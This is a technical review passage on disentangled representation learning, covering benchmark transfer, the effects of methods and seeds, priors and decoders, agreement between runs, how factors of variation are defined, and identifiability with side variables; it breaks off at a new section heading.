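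Models trained on simulated images had much lower MIG scores on the real photographs, even when people could hardly tell the two kinds of image apart. *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) reports FactorVAE scores for a similar test with β-TCVAE. This score has a maximum of 1 and measures whether a factor can be identified from the latent dimension that varies least among images with the same value of that factor.

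| Training images | Test images | β-TCVAE | DEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Simulated | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Real | Real | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Simulated | Real | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Real | Simulated | 0.34 | 0.56 |

DEAR, the method the paper introduces, separated the factors almost perfectly within each dataset, but its score also dropped by about half when the images changed.

The problem in these results is that an encoder trained on simulated images doesn't give the right codes for real ones, or vice versa. The results don't mean that real images produce different axes, since β-TCVAE scored the same on real photographs as on simulated images when it had trained on the photographs.

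The choice of method and settings transferred better than the encoders did. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* picked the model that scored best in simulation, retrained it on real photographs, and compared it with a randomly chosen model. The selected model won 72% of the time with the realistic simulation and 78% with the simple one, compared with 50% expected by chance. Surprisingly, the simple simulation did at least as well, but with only three random seeds per setting, the difference may not mean much.

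### What a complete grid of factors hides

Because dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D contain every combination of their factors equally often, a disentangled code fits the prior distribution of a VAE. A model also never has to generalize to a missing combination, such as a square in a new position. Few real datasets are this complete and balanced. Covering every combination of just seven factors with ten values each takes ten million images, and photographs of people will always contain more tall people with long feet than tall people with short ones.

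High scores on these benchmarks therefore mainly show how well the methods work on unusually favourable data. The scores are still somewhat informative about other data, since weak correlations did little harm and settings that worked better in simulation also tended to work better on photographs. But an average over all factors can stay high while two correlated factors share their axes, so a benchmark for realistic data would need to report correlated pairs separately.

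Recent theory no longer requires all combinations of factor values to be equally common. Like HFS, the guarantees of Simon and colleagues require only that each combination be possible. They could therefore apply to a dataset in which most large objects are red, but not to one in which all large objects are red.

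## How does the choice of method change the axes?

Two people who train on the same data can still get different axes if they use different loss functions, or even just different random seeds. Locatello and colleagues measured how much each of these matters by training six methods on seven datasets, with six settings per method and 50 seeds per setting, for a total of 12,600 models.

All six methods add a penalty to the VAE loss:

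- Beta-VAE and AnnealedVAE limit how much information the code carries. AnnealedVAE, which comes from Burgess and colleagues, starts with a low limit and raises it during training.
- FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise statistical dependence between the latent dimensions.
- DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II penalise the difference between the overall distribution of the codes and a distribution with independent dimensions.

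The six settings varied the strength of the penalty. The networks, optimiser and batch size were the same throughout. The seven datasets were dSprites, 3D Shapes, Cars3D, SmallNORB and three versions of dSprites, one with coloured shapes, one with a noisy background and one with backgrounds cut from Munch's painting *The Scream*.

### Method, strength and seed

Locatello and colleagues then tried to predict each model's disentanglement score from its method and penalty strength. The method alone explained 37% of the variance in the scores, averaged over the study. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed.

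They conclude that the seed and the strength matter more than the method. Their percentages support this for the seed but not clearly for the strength, which adds only 22 percentage points to the method's 37. They seem to rely more on plots of the scores, where the ranges of the six methods overlap heavily and no method is consistently best. The percentages also depend on what the study varied. All six methods are VAEs with the same networks, and including very different methods would probably increase the method's share.

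The seed clearly affected the 50 FactorVAEs trained at each strength on Cars3D. In many cases, a good run with a bad setting beat a bad run with a good one. In Stühmer and colleagues' experiments, the MIG scores usually fell into two groups, because a model either separated the factors well or did not. An average over seeds can then fall between the groups, at a score that few individual models have.

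As the penalty grew stronger, the dimensions of the noisy codes that the decoder receives during training generally became less dependent on each other, as the methods' designers intended. But the dimensions of the mean codes, which people read after training, generally became more dependent. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, whose penalty acts directly on the mean codes.

This may happen because noise can hide a correlation. Suppose the means of two dimensions each have variance 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the encoder adds independent noise with variance 0.9 to each. The noisy values then have variance 1 and a correlation of only 0.09. A penalty on the noisy codes would be close to zero, although the two means carry nearly the same information.

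Locatello and colleagues also tested whether better-separated axes reduce the number of labelled examples needed for later learning. They trained classifiers to recover the factors from each code, and divided the classifiers' accuracy with 100 labelled examples by their accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have a higher ratio. The researchers advise caution about this result, since few of their models were well disentangled, and they did not test other possible benefits such as interpretability.

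### Choosing a model without labels

All the disentanglement scores in the study need labelled factors or control over the process that makes the images, so someone with only unlabelled photographs can't compute them. Locatello and colleagues argue that it isn't enough for a paper to show that some setting and seed reach a high score. Such a result proves that a good model exists but doesn't help anyone find it.

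One way around the problem is to choose the setting on a labeled dataset and then use it on the new one. To test this, they picked a seed, a dataset and a disentanglement score at random, and took the setting that did best there. They then trained a model with that setting and another seed, and compared it with a randomly chosen model. The table shows how often the model with the chosen setting did at least as well, over 10,000 trials.

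| | Same score | Different score |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 80.7% | 62.6% |
| Different dataset | 59.3% | 54.9% |

Picking at random would give about 50%, or slightly more because ties count as successes. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, 80.7% would correspond to an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations, and 59.3% to a third of one. But reaching 80.7% requires labels for the dataset the user wants to analyse. The second row applies to a user without labels. In that case tuning helps only a little, and even with the best setting, the seed is still chosen at random.

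Settings transfer better between datasets that resemble each other. Settings that worked well on dSprites tended to work well on its coloured version too. This may be why transfer from simulation to photographs worked better on MPI3D, where both datasets had the same objects and factors.

Another option is to use a number that training provides. Locatello and colleagues tried the reconstruction error, the KL term, the whole VAE objective and an estimate of the dependence between latent dimensions. Some of these correlated with some disentanglement scores on some datasets, but not consistently. They also looked for a general rule for setting the penalty strength and found none. *DAVA*, a later VAE method, adapts during training so that users don't have to tune the strength for each dataset, and reports competitive scores on several common benchmarks.

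### A dataset with no order in its pixels

The six methods in the large study share one part of the loss, which compares the rebuilt image with the original pixel by pixel. Changing this part can determine whether a model separates the factors at all. Michlo, James and Klein (2022) built XYSquares to show this in *Data Overlap*, an earlier version of their work on perceived distance.

Each XYSquares image has 64 × 64 pixels and contains a red, a green and a blue square, each 8 pixels wide. Each square sits on an 8 × 8 grid. The column and row of each square give six factors with eight values each, so there are 8⁶ = 262,144 images. The grid positions are 8 pixels apart, so neighbouring positions touch but don't overlap. Each square has its own colour channel, so the squares can't interfere with each other.

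When the red square moves, 64 red values fall to zero and 64 others rise to one. This changes 128 of the image's 12,288 values, so the perceived distance is 128/12,288 ≈ 0.0104. The distance is the same whether the square moves by one column or by seven. Michlo and colleagues compare the dataset to a chess piece that can only stand in the middle of a square. A person could easily put the eight positions in order, but the pixel distances contain no information about that order.

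A VAE's reconstruction loss does not favour nearby codes for neighbouring positions, because it penalises confusing column 1 with column 2 exactly as much as confusing column 1 with column 8.

Michlo and colleagues trained beta-VAEs and Ada-GVAEs on XYSquares and four standard datasets. Ada-GVAE is a VAE that trains on pairs of images that share some factors. They tried eight penalty strengths and two latent space sizes, and looked at each method's best result. Both methods did far worse on XYSquares than on the standard datasets. Ada-GVAE's poor result is more surprising, since it receives extra information about which images belong together.

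To check that the missing order was the cause, they moved the grid positions closer together without changing their number. The squares at neighbouring positions then overlap, so small moves change fewer pixels than large ones. A square that moves by $s$ pixels changes $16s$ pixels until $s$ reaches 8, which gives the following distances.

| Grid spacing | Move by 1 position | By 2 | By 3 | By 7 |
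|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 0.0104 | 0.0104 | 0.0104 | 0.0104 |
| 4 pixels | 0.0052 | 0.0104 | 0.0104 | 0.0104 |
| 2 pixels | 0.0026 | 0.0052 | 0.0078 | 0.0104 |
| 1 pixel | 0.0013 | 0.0026 | 0.0039 | 0.0091 |

At a spacing of 4 pixels, the distances show which positions are neighbours, and at 1 pixel they give the complete order. Both methods scored higher as the spacing shrank. Even at 7 pixels the distances contain just enough information to order the positions, but Michlo and colleagues point out that a model would rarely encounter the informative pairs during training.

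### Adding a blurred comparison

The same researchers then went back to the original spacing and changed the loss. They kept the pixel comparison and added a second one between blurred versions of the two images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}}(x, \hat x) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}}\big(\mathrm{blur}(x), \mathrm{blur}(\hat x)\big).$$

The blur replaces each value with the average of the 63 × 63 values around it, separately for each colour. A small square becomes a faint patch that covers much of the canvas. The patches for two nearby positions mostly overlap, and the overlap shrinks as the positions move apart, so the loss now increases with distance. The original comparison has to stay because the decoder could otherwise draw blurry squares without being penalised.

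The weight $\alpha$ is 63² = 3,969, which compensates for how faint the patches are. Where the averaging window contains a whole square, the blurred value is 64/3,969 ≈ 0.016. Squaring this gives about 0.00026, and multiplying by 3,969 gives about 1.

With the new loss, the MIG and DCI scores of both methods rose substantially, though the images, factors and type of network had not changed. The distances between the mean codes of a trained beta-VAE now followed the order of the positions, as the blurred distances did.

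This is strong evidence that the reconstruction loss can determine whether a VAE finds the factors. It is weaker evidence for blurring as a remedy, because Michlo and colleagues chose the blur knowing that every factor in XYSquares is a position. A blur this wide would help little with a property that depends on fine detail. They also warn that a loss adapted to one factor may make another harder to learn. *Disentanglement using Vaes resembles distance learning and requires overlapping data* (2022), Michlo's dissertation, reports that a model can also learn such losses, which would remove the need to design them by hand but not the need to decide which images should count as close.

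With the plain pixel loss, the beta-VAE still placed a few images closer together than others, although all the distances it trained on were equal. The explanation doesn't fully account for this. Michlo and colleagues suspect that the neural networks themselves are biased, but they leave the question open.

### Priors with preferred directions

Designers can also replace the standard normal prior with one that prefers some directions to others. Stühmer and colleagues start from a family of priors that includes the normal distribution:

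$$p(z) \propto \exp\Big(-\tau \sum_j \lvert z_j \rvert^{p}\Big).$$

With $p = 2$ the prior is a normal distribution, and in two dimensions its contour lines are circles. With $p = 1$ the contours are diamonds, and as $p$ grows they approach squares with sides parallel to the axes. A prior with any exponent other than 2 therefore changes when the latent space rotates, and the model can lower its loss by rotating its codes to match the prior.

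ISA-VAE sorts the latent dimensions into groups and uses one exponent within the groups and another between them. For dSprites, these were set to 2.2 and 2.1 respectively. Values above 2 favour position axes that follow the rows and columns of the image, while values below 2 favour the diagonals.

On dSprites, ISA-VAE helped most when the penalty on information was weak. These are the MIG scores of models that Stühmer and colleagues selected as representative of the better half of their runs:

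| β | Beta-VAE | ISA-VAE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

The prior's advantage also shrank on Cars3D as β increased, probably because a higher β strengthens the alignment that a VAE gets from its independent noise, so the prior has less to add. Models with a low β reconstruct images more accurately, so the prior is useful when both separate factors and sharp reconstructions are needed.

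Stühmer and colleagues chose the prior's exponents by hand, so the axes partly reflect what they already knew about the data. They picked a flat prior for dSprites because it suited the orientation they wanted for the position axes. For computer-generated faces, they used an exponent of 1.9 within the groups because a peaked prior gave better results. In a further experiment, the model learned the exponents within the groups during training, starting from 2.0. On the faces, the most common results for three groups were 1.95, 1.98 and 2.17. These are small departures from a normal distribution, but the models with learned exponents had the highest MIG scores on that dataset, at β = 1.

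Stühmer and colleagues also emphasise that their prior does not have independent dimensions, which the impossibility proof of Locatello and colleagues assumes. This doesn't help much, because a prior with preferred directions gives the right axes only if the real factors have a matching distribution, and we can't confirm that they do from unlabelled images.

### Decoders, image generators and diffusion models

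Some methods change the decoder instead. A *spatial broadcast decoder* copies the code to every pixel location and attaches that location's horizontal and vertical coordinates. To draw a ball at a certain place, the network can compare these coordinates with two numbers in the code. An ordinary decoder isn't given the coordinates, so it has to build up the position through several layers.

This decoder makes it easy to represent position as two smooth numbers, separate from colour or shape. It has less influence on which two numbers the model uses. A network layer can subtract a weighted sum of two latent dimensions from a coordinate as easily as it can subtract one dimension, so a code for the two diagonals is almost as easy to decode as a code for rows and columns. The choice between them therefore still depends on the noise and the prior. The decoder also has no obvious effect on properties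 unrelated to position, such as the hue of a wall.

GANSpace finds axes in trained image generators such as StyleGAN, which turn a random vector into an intermediate code and then into a picture. It collects many intermediate codes, runs PCA on them, and lets the user change a picture by moving its code along each principal direction. The user then names each direction by looking at how the picture changes, as with a latent traversal.

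GANSpace's axes are the perpendicular directions in which the generator's intermediate codes vary most. A VAE's independent noise also leads to something like PCA, but its directions are perpendicular in pixel space, and the importance of each depends on how much it changes the pixels. In GANSpace, a property gets an early axis if the generator happens to spread it widely over the intermediate codes, even if it changes few pixels. If two properties have almost the same variance in these codes, PCA can return any rotation of their axes, and a new sample of codes may give a different one. Two factors whose directions in the intermediate code are not perpendicular cannot both get their own axis.

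Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps, can also serve as decoders. *DisDiff* starts from a trained diffusion model and learns a code whose parts each steer the denoising separately. Its loss favours parts that have separate effects, so if one part is changed and the new image is encoded, only that part of the code should differ.

A part that blends two factors can pass this test. If one part stands for size plus redness and another for size minus redness, changing the first leaves the second unchanged, as long as the encoder measures the same two blends. If the method finds size and redness themselves, something else must favour them, presumably the structure of the networks and the way the diffusion model learned to generate images. The axes of *DisDiff* are therefore harder to predict than those of a beta-VAE. *DisDiff*'s names for its parts on Cars3D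 also suggest that its axes need not follow the labelled factors.

Among recent methods, the normalizing flows of Simon and colleagues (2026) have the most explicit preference for certain axes. Their penalty favours directions that are perpendicular in pixel space, so a user can at least ask whether the factors of interest are perpendicular there too.

### Agreement between runs

Comparing several models may help even if nobody can score a single model without labels. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* introduced Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), which compares trained models in pairs and ranks those that agree with others higher. UDR builds on Rolínek and colleagues' explanation. If independent noise pulls a VAE towards particular axes, the runs that reach them should match except for the order and sign of their dimensions, while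 runs that miss them can be wrong in many different ways.

A small example shows how such a comparison works. Let size and wall colour be independent standard normal factors, and take four runs with two dimensions each:

- Run A has one dimension for size and one for wall colour.
- Run B has wall colour first and size second, with the sign of size reversed.
- Run C has the sum and the difference of size and wall colour, each divided by √2.
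- Run D has the same two blends as C in the opposite order.

Every dimension of A has a correlation of 1 or −1 with one dimension of B and 0 with the other, so the two runs agree. Between A and C, all four correlations have an absolute value of 0.71, so no dimension of A matches one dimension of C better than the other. But C and D agree as perfectly as A and B do.

UDR selected models about as well as methods that use labels, across 5,400 models of six types. Locatello and colleagues found no way to tell good runs from bad ones without supervision, but the two results are compatible because the label-free numbers they tested don't measure agreement between models. *DAVA* also proposes a label-free measure, called PIPE, and reports that it correlates with the scores that need labels. Researchers can check such a correlation only on labeled datasets, most of which are artificial and balanced,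 so they have to assume that it holds for ordinary photographs.

Agreement between runs is good evidence against one kind of arbitrariness, in which nothing in the data or the method favours any rotation of two dimensions. In that case, each run would end up at a random angle. Ignoring order and sign, angles repeat every 90 degrees, so a second run would come within 5 degrees of the first with a probability of 10/90, or about 11%. The probability that four more runs would all come within 5 degrees of the first is about 1 in 6,600.

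However, runs can also agree because of the method or an accident of the dataset. If large objects tend to be red, well-trained runs could all learn the same blend of size and redness. The faint patterns that Zietlow and colleagues added to 3D Shapes could also lead many runs to the same entangled code. Models of either kind might get high UDR scores.

Changing the method as well as the seed is a more demanding test. On dSprites, runs with a flat prior might all find rows and columns, while runs with a peaked prior might all find diagonals. Each group would look reliable, and only comparing them would show that the designer's choice of prior had determined the axes. Axes that stay the same when the prior, reconstruction loss and decoder change are more likely to come from the data, although the data may still favour a blend of factors.

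Disagreement between runs can also have different causes. The axes may be arbitrary, as they were for the evenly filled square of Rolínek and colleagues, or training may have stopped at a poor solution. One should therefore check whether the disagreeing runs reached equally good values of the same loss before concluding that nothing determines the axes.

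## Who decides what counts as a single dimension?

Even if every method and random seed produced the same axes, their scores would still depend on the list of factors researchers compare them with. Michlo and colleagues point out that researchers choose this list and that the literature largely ignores the choice. Researchers can describe colour by red, green and blue, by hue, saturation and brightness, or by named categories. They can also split one factor into several or merge several into one.

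Suppose a dataset has six equally frequent colours: red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta. A screen produces them with red, green and blue light, each of which is on for three of the six. One code has a single dimension for hue, and another has a dimension for each light. Their MIG scores, which measure how far each factor's best dimension is ahead of the second best, are:

| Code | Label: hue | Labels: red, green and blue light |
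|---|---|---|
| One dimension for hue | 1 | 1 |
| One dimension for each light | 0 | 0.92 |

The second code scores 0 for hue because all three of its dimensions are equally informative about hue. It scores slightly below 1 against its own labels because black and white are missing from the dataset, which makes the three lights slightly dependent. The hue code scores 1 in both columns because MIG doesn't penalise one dimension for encoding several factors. DCI disentanglement does, so in the last column the hue code scores 0 and the second code scores 1.

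### Four objects and three properties

The choice between lists of factors is harder to dismiss as a choice of units when the rival factors are different properties. For example, a dataset might contain red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles, all equally frequent. Three possible factors are colour (A), shape (B), and whether the object is a "red square or blue circle" (C).

| Object | A | B | C |
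|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | red | square | yes |
| Red circle | red | circle | no |
| Blue square | blue | square | no |
| Blue circle | blue | circle | yes |

Any two of these properties are independent, and together they identify the object. For example, half of the red objects and half of the blue ones have property C. A and C therefore describe the objects as completely as A and B do.

Now take a code with one dimension for A and one for B. Each property has an entropy of 1 bit. If the labels are A and B, each label has one dimension that carries 1 bit about it and another that carries none:

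$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1-0}{1} + \frac{1-0}{1}\right) = 1.$$

If the labels are A and C, the first term stays the same. But neither colour alone nor shape alone carries any information about C, so the second term is zero:

$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1-0}{1} + \frac{0-0}{1}\right) = 0.5.$$

Conversely, a code for A and C scores 1 against its own labels and 0.5 against A and B. Counting how often each object occurs can't break the tie, just as it can't for the floor and wall hues of 3D Shapes.

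Something other than these statistics must favour B, possibly how the objects look. On a white background, the green light in a pixel near the square's corner is off for squares and on for circles, whatever their colour. B predicts this green light by itself, whereas A and C predict it only together. In *Disentangled Representations via Synergy Minimization*, Ver Steeg, Brekelmans and colleagues (2017) use the term *synergy* for information that several variables provide together but none provides alone. They propose looking for codes with little synergy, which here means A and B.

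They tested the idea on images of three-letter handwritten words. The letters were not independent, because only 149 of the 512 possible combinations were English words that the model saw in training. Their method separated the letters, but methods that rely on independence failed.

Synergy depends on the observations, though. If we put the four objects on a black background and use pure red and pure blue, B loses its advantage. The corner pixel now has red light only for a red square, and "red and square" and "red and C" describe that object equally well. Perceived distance doesn't help either, because if the square and the circle have the same area, a red square is as far from a blue square as from a blue circle.

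Ver Steeg and colleagues make the same point with an example about jellyfish. They imagine a language with the words "grue", for things that are green by day and blue at night, and "bleen", for the reverse. If the poisonous jellyfish are grue and the harmless ones bleen, speakers of that language can give a shorter warning than we can, even though their words look needlessly complicated to us.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman coined "grue" and defined it with a fixed date instead of day and night. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts his pessimistic conclusion that we prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in our practices, perhaps by historical accident. It also describes W. V. Quine's reply that evolution shaped our senses to respond to properties that reliably helped our ancestors survive. Quine's reply explains why a person would choose B over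 C, but it doesn't explain why a neural network would, unless something in its training has a similar effect.

### Defining factors by what can change

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, start from transformations instead of properties. Their example is a grid world with one object that can move left, right, up or down and change colour in steps around a circle of hues. An object that leaves the grid on one side comes back on the opposite side.

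These changes form a *group*, a set of transformations in which any two can follow one another and each can be undone. This group splits into three smaller ones:

$$G = G_x \times G_y \times G_c,$$

for horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes. A transformation in one of them changes one property and leaves the other two fixed.

Let $f$ be the map from the state of the world to its code. The definition has two main requirements. First, the code must change in step with the world:

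$$f(g \cdot w) = g \cdot f(w) \quad \text{for every transformation } g \text{ and state } w.$$

First, moving the object and then encoding it must give the same result as encoding it and then applying a matching change to the code. Second, the code must split into parts, called subspaces, so that each smaller group changes only its own part.

On a grid with six columns, six rows and six hues, an object in column 2 and row 4 with hue 5 could have the code (2, 4, 5). A step to the right changes the code to (3, 4, 5). A step to the right from column 5, the last column, makes the first number jump back to 0. Higgins and colleagues also give a version that avoids these jumps by representing each property as a point on a circle, using two numbers. Each step then rotates one pair of numbers and leaves the other two pairs unchanged.

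This definition settles some old disputes by allowing a factor to have several dimensions and any basis within its subspace. A circular factor can therefore use a sine and a cosine, and a colour subspace can use hue or the amounts of red, green and blue. *Learning Group Structure and Disentangled Representations of Dynamical Environments* (2020) also credits the definition with clarifying what counts as a factor, which factors can be separated, and how many dimensions each one needs.

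But the definition doesn't determine the axes, because Higgins and colleagues explicitly don't require the subspaces to line up with the individual numbers in the code. The code that stores the sum and difference of size and wall colour therefore satisfies the definition, since each factor moves it along its own diagonal of the latent space. The definition identifies which directions should have an axis, but the axes still have to be rotated to match them.

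### Where the choice comes back

The definition also depends on how somebody splits the group. For the four objects there are three possible changes, apart from doing nothing:

| Change | A (colour) | B (shape) | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | changes | stays | changes |
| Shape only | stays | changes | changes |
| Colour and shape together | changes | changes | stays |

If we take the first two changes as basic, the factors are A and B. If we take the last two, the factors are A and C, because each change alters one of them and leaves the other fixed. Both choices split the same group, and each gives a code that is disentangled with respect to its own split. When we call a change "colour only", we already assume that shape is a property and C is not.

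Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that the group of their grid world may also split into parts that mix colour with position. They call such splits possible but not natural. They assume that the structure of the world dictates a natural split, and leave how to find it for later work.

A group can also split further than anyone wants. Number the six hues from 0 to 5 in the order red, yellow, green, cyan, blue, magenta. Moving three steps around the circle swaps each colour with its complement, and moving two steps goes from red to green to blue. These two changes generate independent factors: whether the colour uses one light or two, and which complementary pair it belongs to. Hue is therefore one factor or two, depending on the split. (The paper's own example is a circle of four steps, but this one doesn't split. The number of steps has to be a product of numbers without a common divisor,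 such as 2 × 3.)

Higgins and colleagues expect an agent to find useful splits by acting. Gravity, for example, makes vertical movement different from horizontal movement. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) argues that acting is necessary, because still images don't show which transformation leads from one state to another. The splits an agent finds also depend on its body. A robot whose motors drive it along the diagonals of a room would have a reason to treat the diagonals as basic.

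### Rotations and irreversible changes

The definition rules out some factors that seem natural, such as the three angles, one around each axis, that most people would use to describe an object's orientation. Rotations around different axes don't commute, meaning that their order matters. If you turn an object by 90 degrees around the $x$ axis and then by 90 degrees around the $y$ axis, the side that faced up, along $z$, ends up facing along $-y$. In the opposite order, it ends up facing along $x$.

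If rotation about each axis changed only its own part of the code, the order of rotations could not matter. In three dimensions the order does matter, so the group of rotations cannot be split into three independent parts. Orientation has to stay together in one subspace, although it can still be separate from colour. Higgins and colleagues present this as a virtue because it explains why some attempts at disentangling must fail.

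The choice of transformations also determines whether viewpoint should be split into two factors. Cars3D has separate labels for camera elevation and for the viewing angle around the car. This split is reasonable if the car can only turn on a turntable and the camera can only be raised on an arm, because the order of those changes doesn't matter. It isn't reasonable if the car can tumble freely, because the order of rotations then affects the result.

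Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2023), in *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, raise a different objection. In a group, every transformation has an inverse, so the definition can't cover irreversible actions, such as breaking an object. It also can't cover actions that have no effect once a limit is reached. In 3D Shapes, for example, size has a largest value and the camera stops at 30 degrees. If "make it larger" has no effect on the largest object, a later "make it smaller" doesn't undo it, because the object ends up smaller than it started. The grid world avoids this problem only because its edges wrap around. Dean and colleagues extend the definition to actions that don't form a group, but their work is purely mathematical, and they too start from a given set of actions.

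### What the scores presuppose

Scores build in further assumptions about what a factor is. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) notes that some researchers define disentanglement as something closer to completeness, meaning that each factor may affect only one dimension. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) gives an example using rectangles of length $x$ and width $y$. The code $(x, x^2, y, y^3)$ fails this definition even though none of its dimensions mixes length and width, while a code with a single dimension always passes, even if it mixes them.

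Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, studied what happens when a score's assumptions don't fit the factors. Their running example is a resistor in a circuit, described by its temperature $T$, resistance $R$, current $I$ and voltage $V$. All four are measurable, but two laws connect them:

$$R = R_0\big(1 + \alpha(T - T_0)\big), \qquad V = IR.$$

With $R_0$ = 100 ohms, $\alpha$ = 0.004 per degree, a temperature 25 degrees above $T_0$ and a current of 0.02 amperes, the resistance must be 110 ohms and the voltage 2.2 volts. Only two of the four factors (temperature, current, resistance and voltage) can vary freely, so a code for $T$ and $I$ alone loses no information.

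Disentanglement scores work badly in this case. Suppose a code copies all four quantities. Temperature and resistance determine each other, so the two dimensions that copy them are equally informative about both, and MIG is 0 for each quantity. Joshi and colleagues prove that DCI disentanglement can also fall below 1 for a perfect code when one factor determines another, if the predictor is flexible enough to find the relation.

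They also built codes that left out some factors. When the missing factor was the cube of one that remained, DCI disentanglement and $R^2$ (the share of the factors' variance that a predictor can explain) stayed near 1, as they should. When the missing factor depended jointly on two others, as voltage does, the scores dropped although no information was missing. Property C also depends jointly on two others, A and B. If a benchmark labelled all three, a code for A and B would get a MIG of 0.67, and adding a third dimension for C would raise it to 1 without adding any information.

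Disentanglement scores can be too low or too high depending on the number of dimensions. The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) pairs each factor with one dimension and averages the correlations. One version of MCC was about 0.85 when each factor took up two dimensions, a sine and a cosine, and about 0.65 with ten dimensions per factor, though every factor was still recoverable. DCI disentanglement stayed near 1 in these cases. But for codes that mixed all the factors linearly, it rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of dimensions grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors. Someone comparing models with different numbers of dimensions could mistake this rise for better disentanglement.

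Joshi and colleagues built all their codes by hand, so the errors come from the scores and not from training. Their results therefore don't show how often trained models run into these problems. Their analysis also doesn't cover discrete factors such as shape. They prove that leaving out independent factors doesn't lower DCI disentanglement when data are plentiful, which is inconsistent with their description of one experiment as showing a steady decline.

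### Convention, cause or purpose

These disputes stem from different views of what a factor is. Michlo and colleagues call the factors in benchmarks "ultimately subjective", since one could build infinitely many datasets with infinitely many lists of factors. On this view, a model that finds hue has matched a human convention, and people will have to adapt the model's distances to the task to get better results.

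A convention can still be firmly based on perception. *Formalising Concepts as Grounded Abstractions* (2021) relates disentangled factors to the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's distinction between integral and separable dimensions. Two dimensions, such as hue and brightness, are integral if an object can't have a value on one without a value on the other. Psychologists test a related distinction by asking people to sort objects by one property while another varies. As *Studying the Separability of Visual Channel Pairs in Symbol Maps* (2026) explains, the second property interferes strongly with the sorting if the two are integral and only a little if they are separable.

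*Bivariate Separable-Dimension Glyphs can Improve Visual Analysis of Holistic Features* (2017) describes a scale between these extremes. The red–green and yellow–blue components of colour are at the integral end, followed by width and height, while colour and shape are more separable. This supports treating A and B as two factors, but gives less support to splitting colour into components or a rectangle into width and height, as benchmarks could easily do.

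On the causal view, factors are parts of the world that have different effects or can be changed separately. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024) gives the example of a red rubber ball. Explaining why it bounces requires distinguishing its material from its colour, whatever conventions one has. The causal view also gives a good reason to prefer B to C. Paint changes an object's colour and a file changes its shape, but changing the colour while keeping C fixed requires using both tools at once.

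However, mechanisms vary. A factory might have one lever that swaps both the paint and the mould, and another that swaps only the mould. These levers control A and C. On the causal view, the answer is a matter of fact once we specify the mechanisms, but we can't tell from images of the finished objects which factory made them.

On a third view, factors are judged by their usefulness for a task. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) values disentangling because a model could learn a new task more easily if the task depended on only a few factors. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) defines the factors as whatever is relevant to the task and treats everything else as nuisance. For example, an object's orientation is a factor for a robot that has to grasp the object but a nuisance for a program that only names it. This definition avoids the need to agree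 on a single correct list of factors, but someone who trains a model before knowing the task can't use it to produce a list. *Representation Learning* (2012) recommends separating as many factors as possible for this reason, but that again requires some idea of what the factors are that doesn't depend on the task.

The three views can give very different answers for the resistor. Engineers have names and meters for all four quantities, so the conventional choice is four factors. The causal answer depends on the equipment, since some power supplies fix the voltage and let the current follow, while others do the opposite. Someone worried about overheating may need only the temperature. Joshi and colleagues favour the view based on purpose, arguing that the right level of description depends on the task and can't be determined from the representation alone.

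## What extra information makes the axes determinate?

Even after someone has decided that size and wall colour should have separate dimensions, a method isn't guaranteed to find those dimensions from unlabelled images alone. A guarantee requires either more data, such as the time each image was taken, or an assumption about how the factors produce the images. Researchers have proved results of both kinds, and each result depends on something that changes when the axes rotate.

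### A side variable

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) introduced the identifiable VAE, or iVAE. It needs a second observation $u$ for every image, such as a class label, a time index or the sound that accompanies a video frame. The factors must be independent of each other for any given value of $u$, and their distributions must change with $u$.

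To see how this excludes a rotation, suppose photographs of a room come from two studios, and object size and wall colour are independent Gaussian factors in both. Both factors have variance 1 in the first studio, but the second has objects with a wider range of sizes, so size has variance 4 there. A 45-degree rotation replaces the two factors with their sum and difference, each divided by √2. These are independent in the first studio, but in the second they each have variance 2.5 and their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so their correlation is 0.6. Only separate axes for size and wall colour are independent in both studios.

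The side variable must affect the factors differently. If both variances rose to 4, the rotation would again be undetectable. Changing only the means doesn't help either, because it moves the Gaussian cloud without changing its shape. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) describes an iVAE in which only the means depend on the side variable. It mentions recovery only up to a linear transformation, which can still mix the factors.

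Two studios are not enough when the images depend nonlinearly on the factors. If the means and variances of $d$ Gaussian factors both depend on $u$, the theorem requires at least $2d + 1$ values of $u$ that change those means and variances in sufficiently different ways, so six factors would need at least 13 studios. The data then determine the factors up to their order and a separate change of scale for each. Khemakhem and colleagues tested iVAE on simulated signals whose variances changed from one stretch of time to the next.

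Their proof covers the generative model, regardless of how it is trained, and training adds further requirements. According to *I Don't Need u* (2021), the theory applies to a trained iVAE only if the model is infinitely flexible, the encoder can produce the exact distribution of codes for each image, the data are infinite and training finds the global optimum. Even then, noise in an image can hide its exact factor values, and *Towards Principled Causal Effect Estimation by Deep Identifiable Models* (2021) describes full recovery only in the limit where the noise vanishes. The independence assumption may also be false. For example, if large objects tend to be red within each studio, separate axes for size and redness violate it.

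### Sparse changes over time

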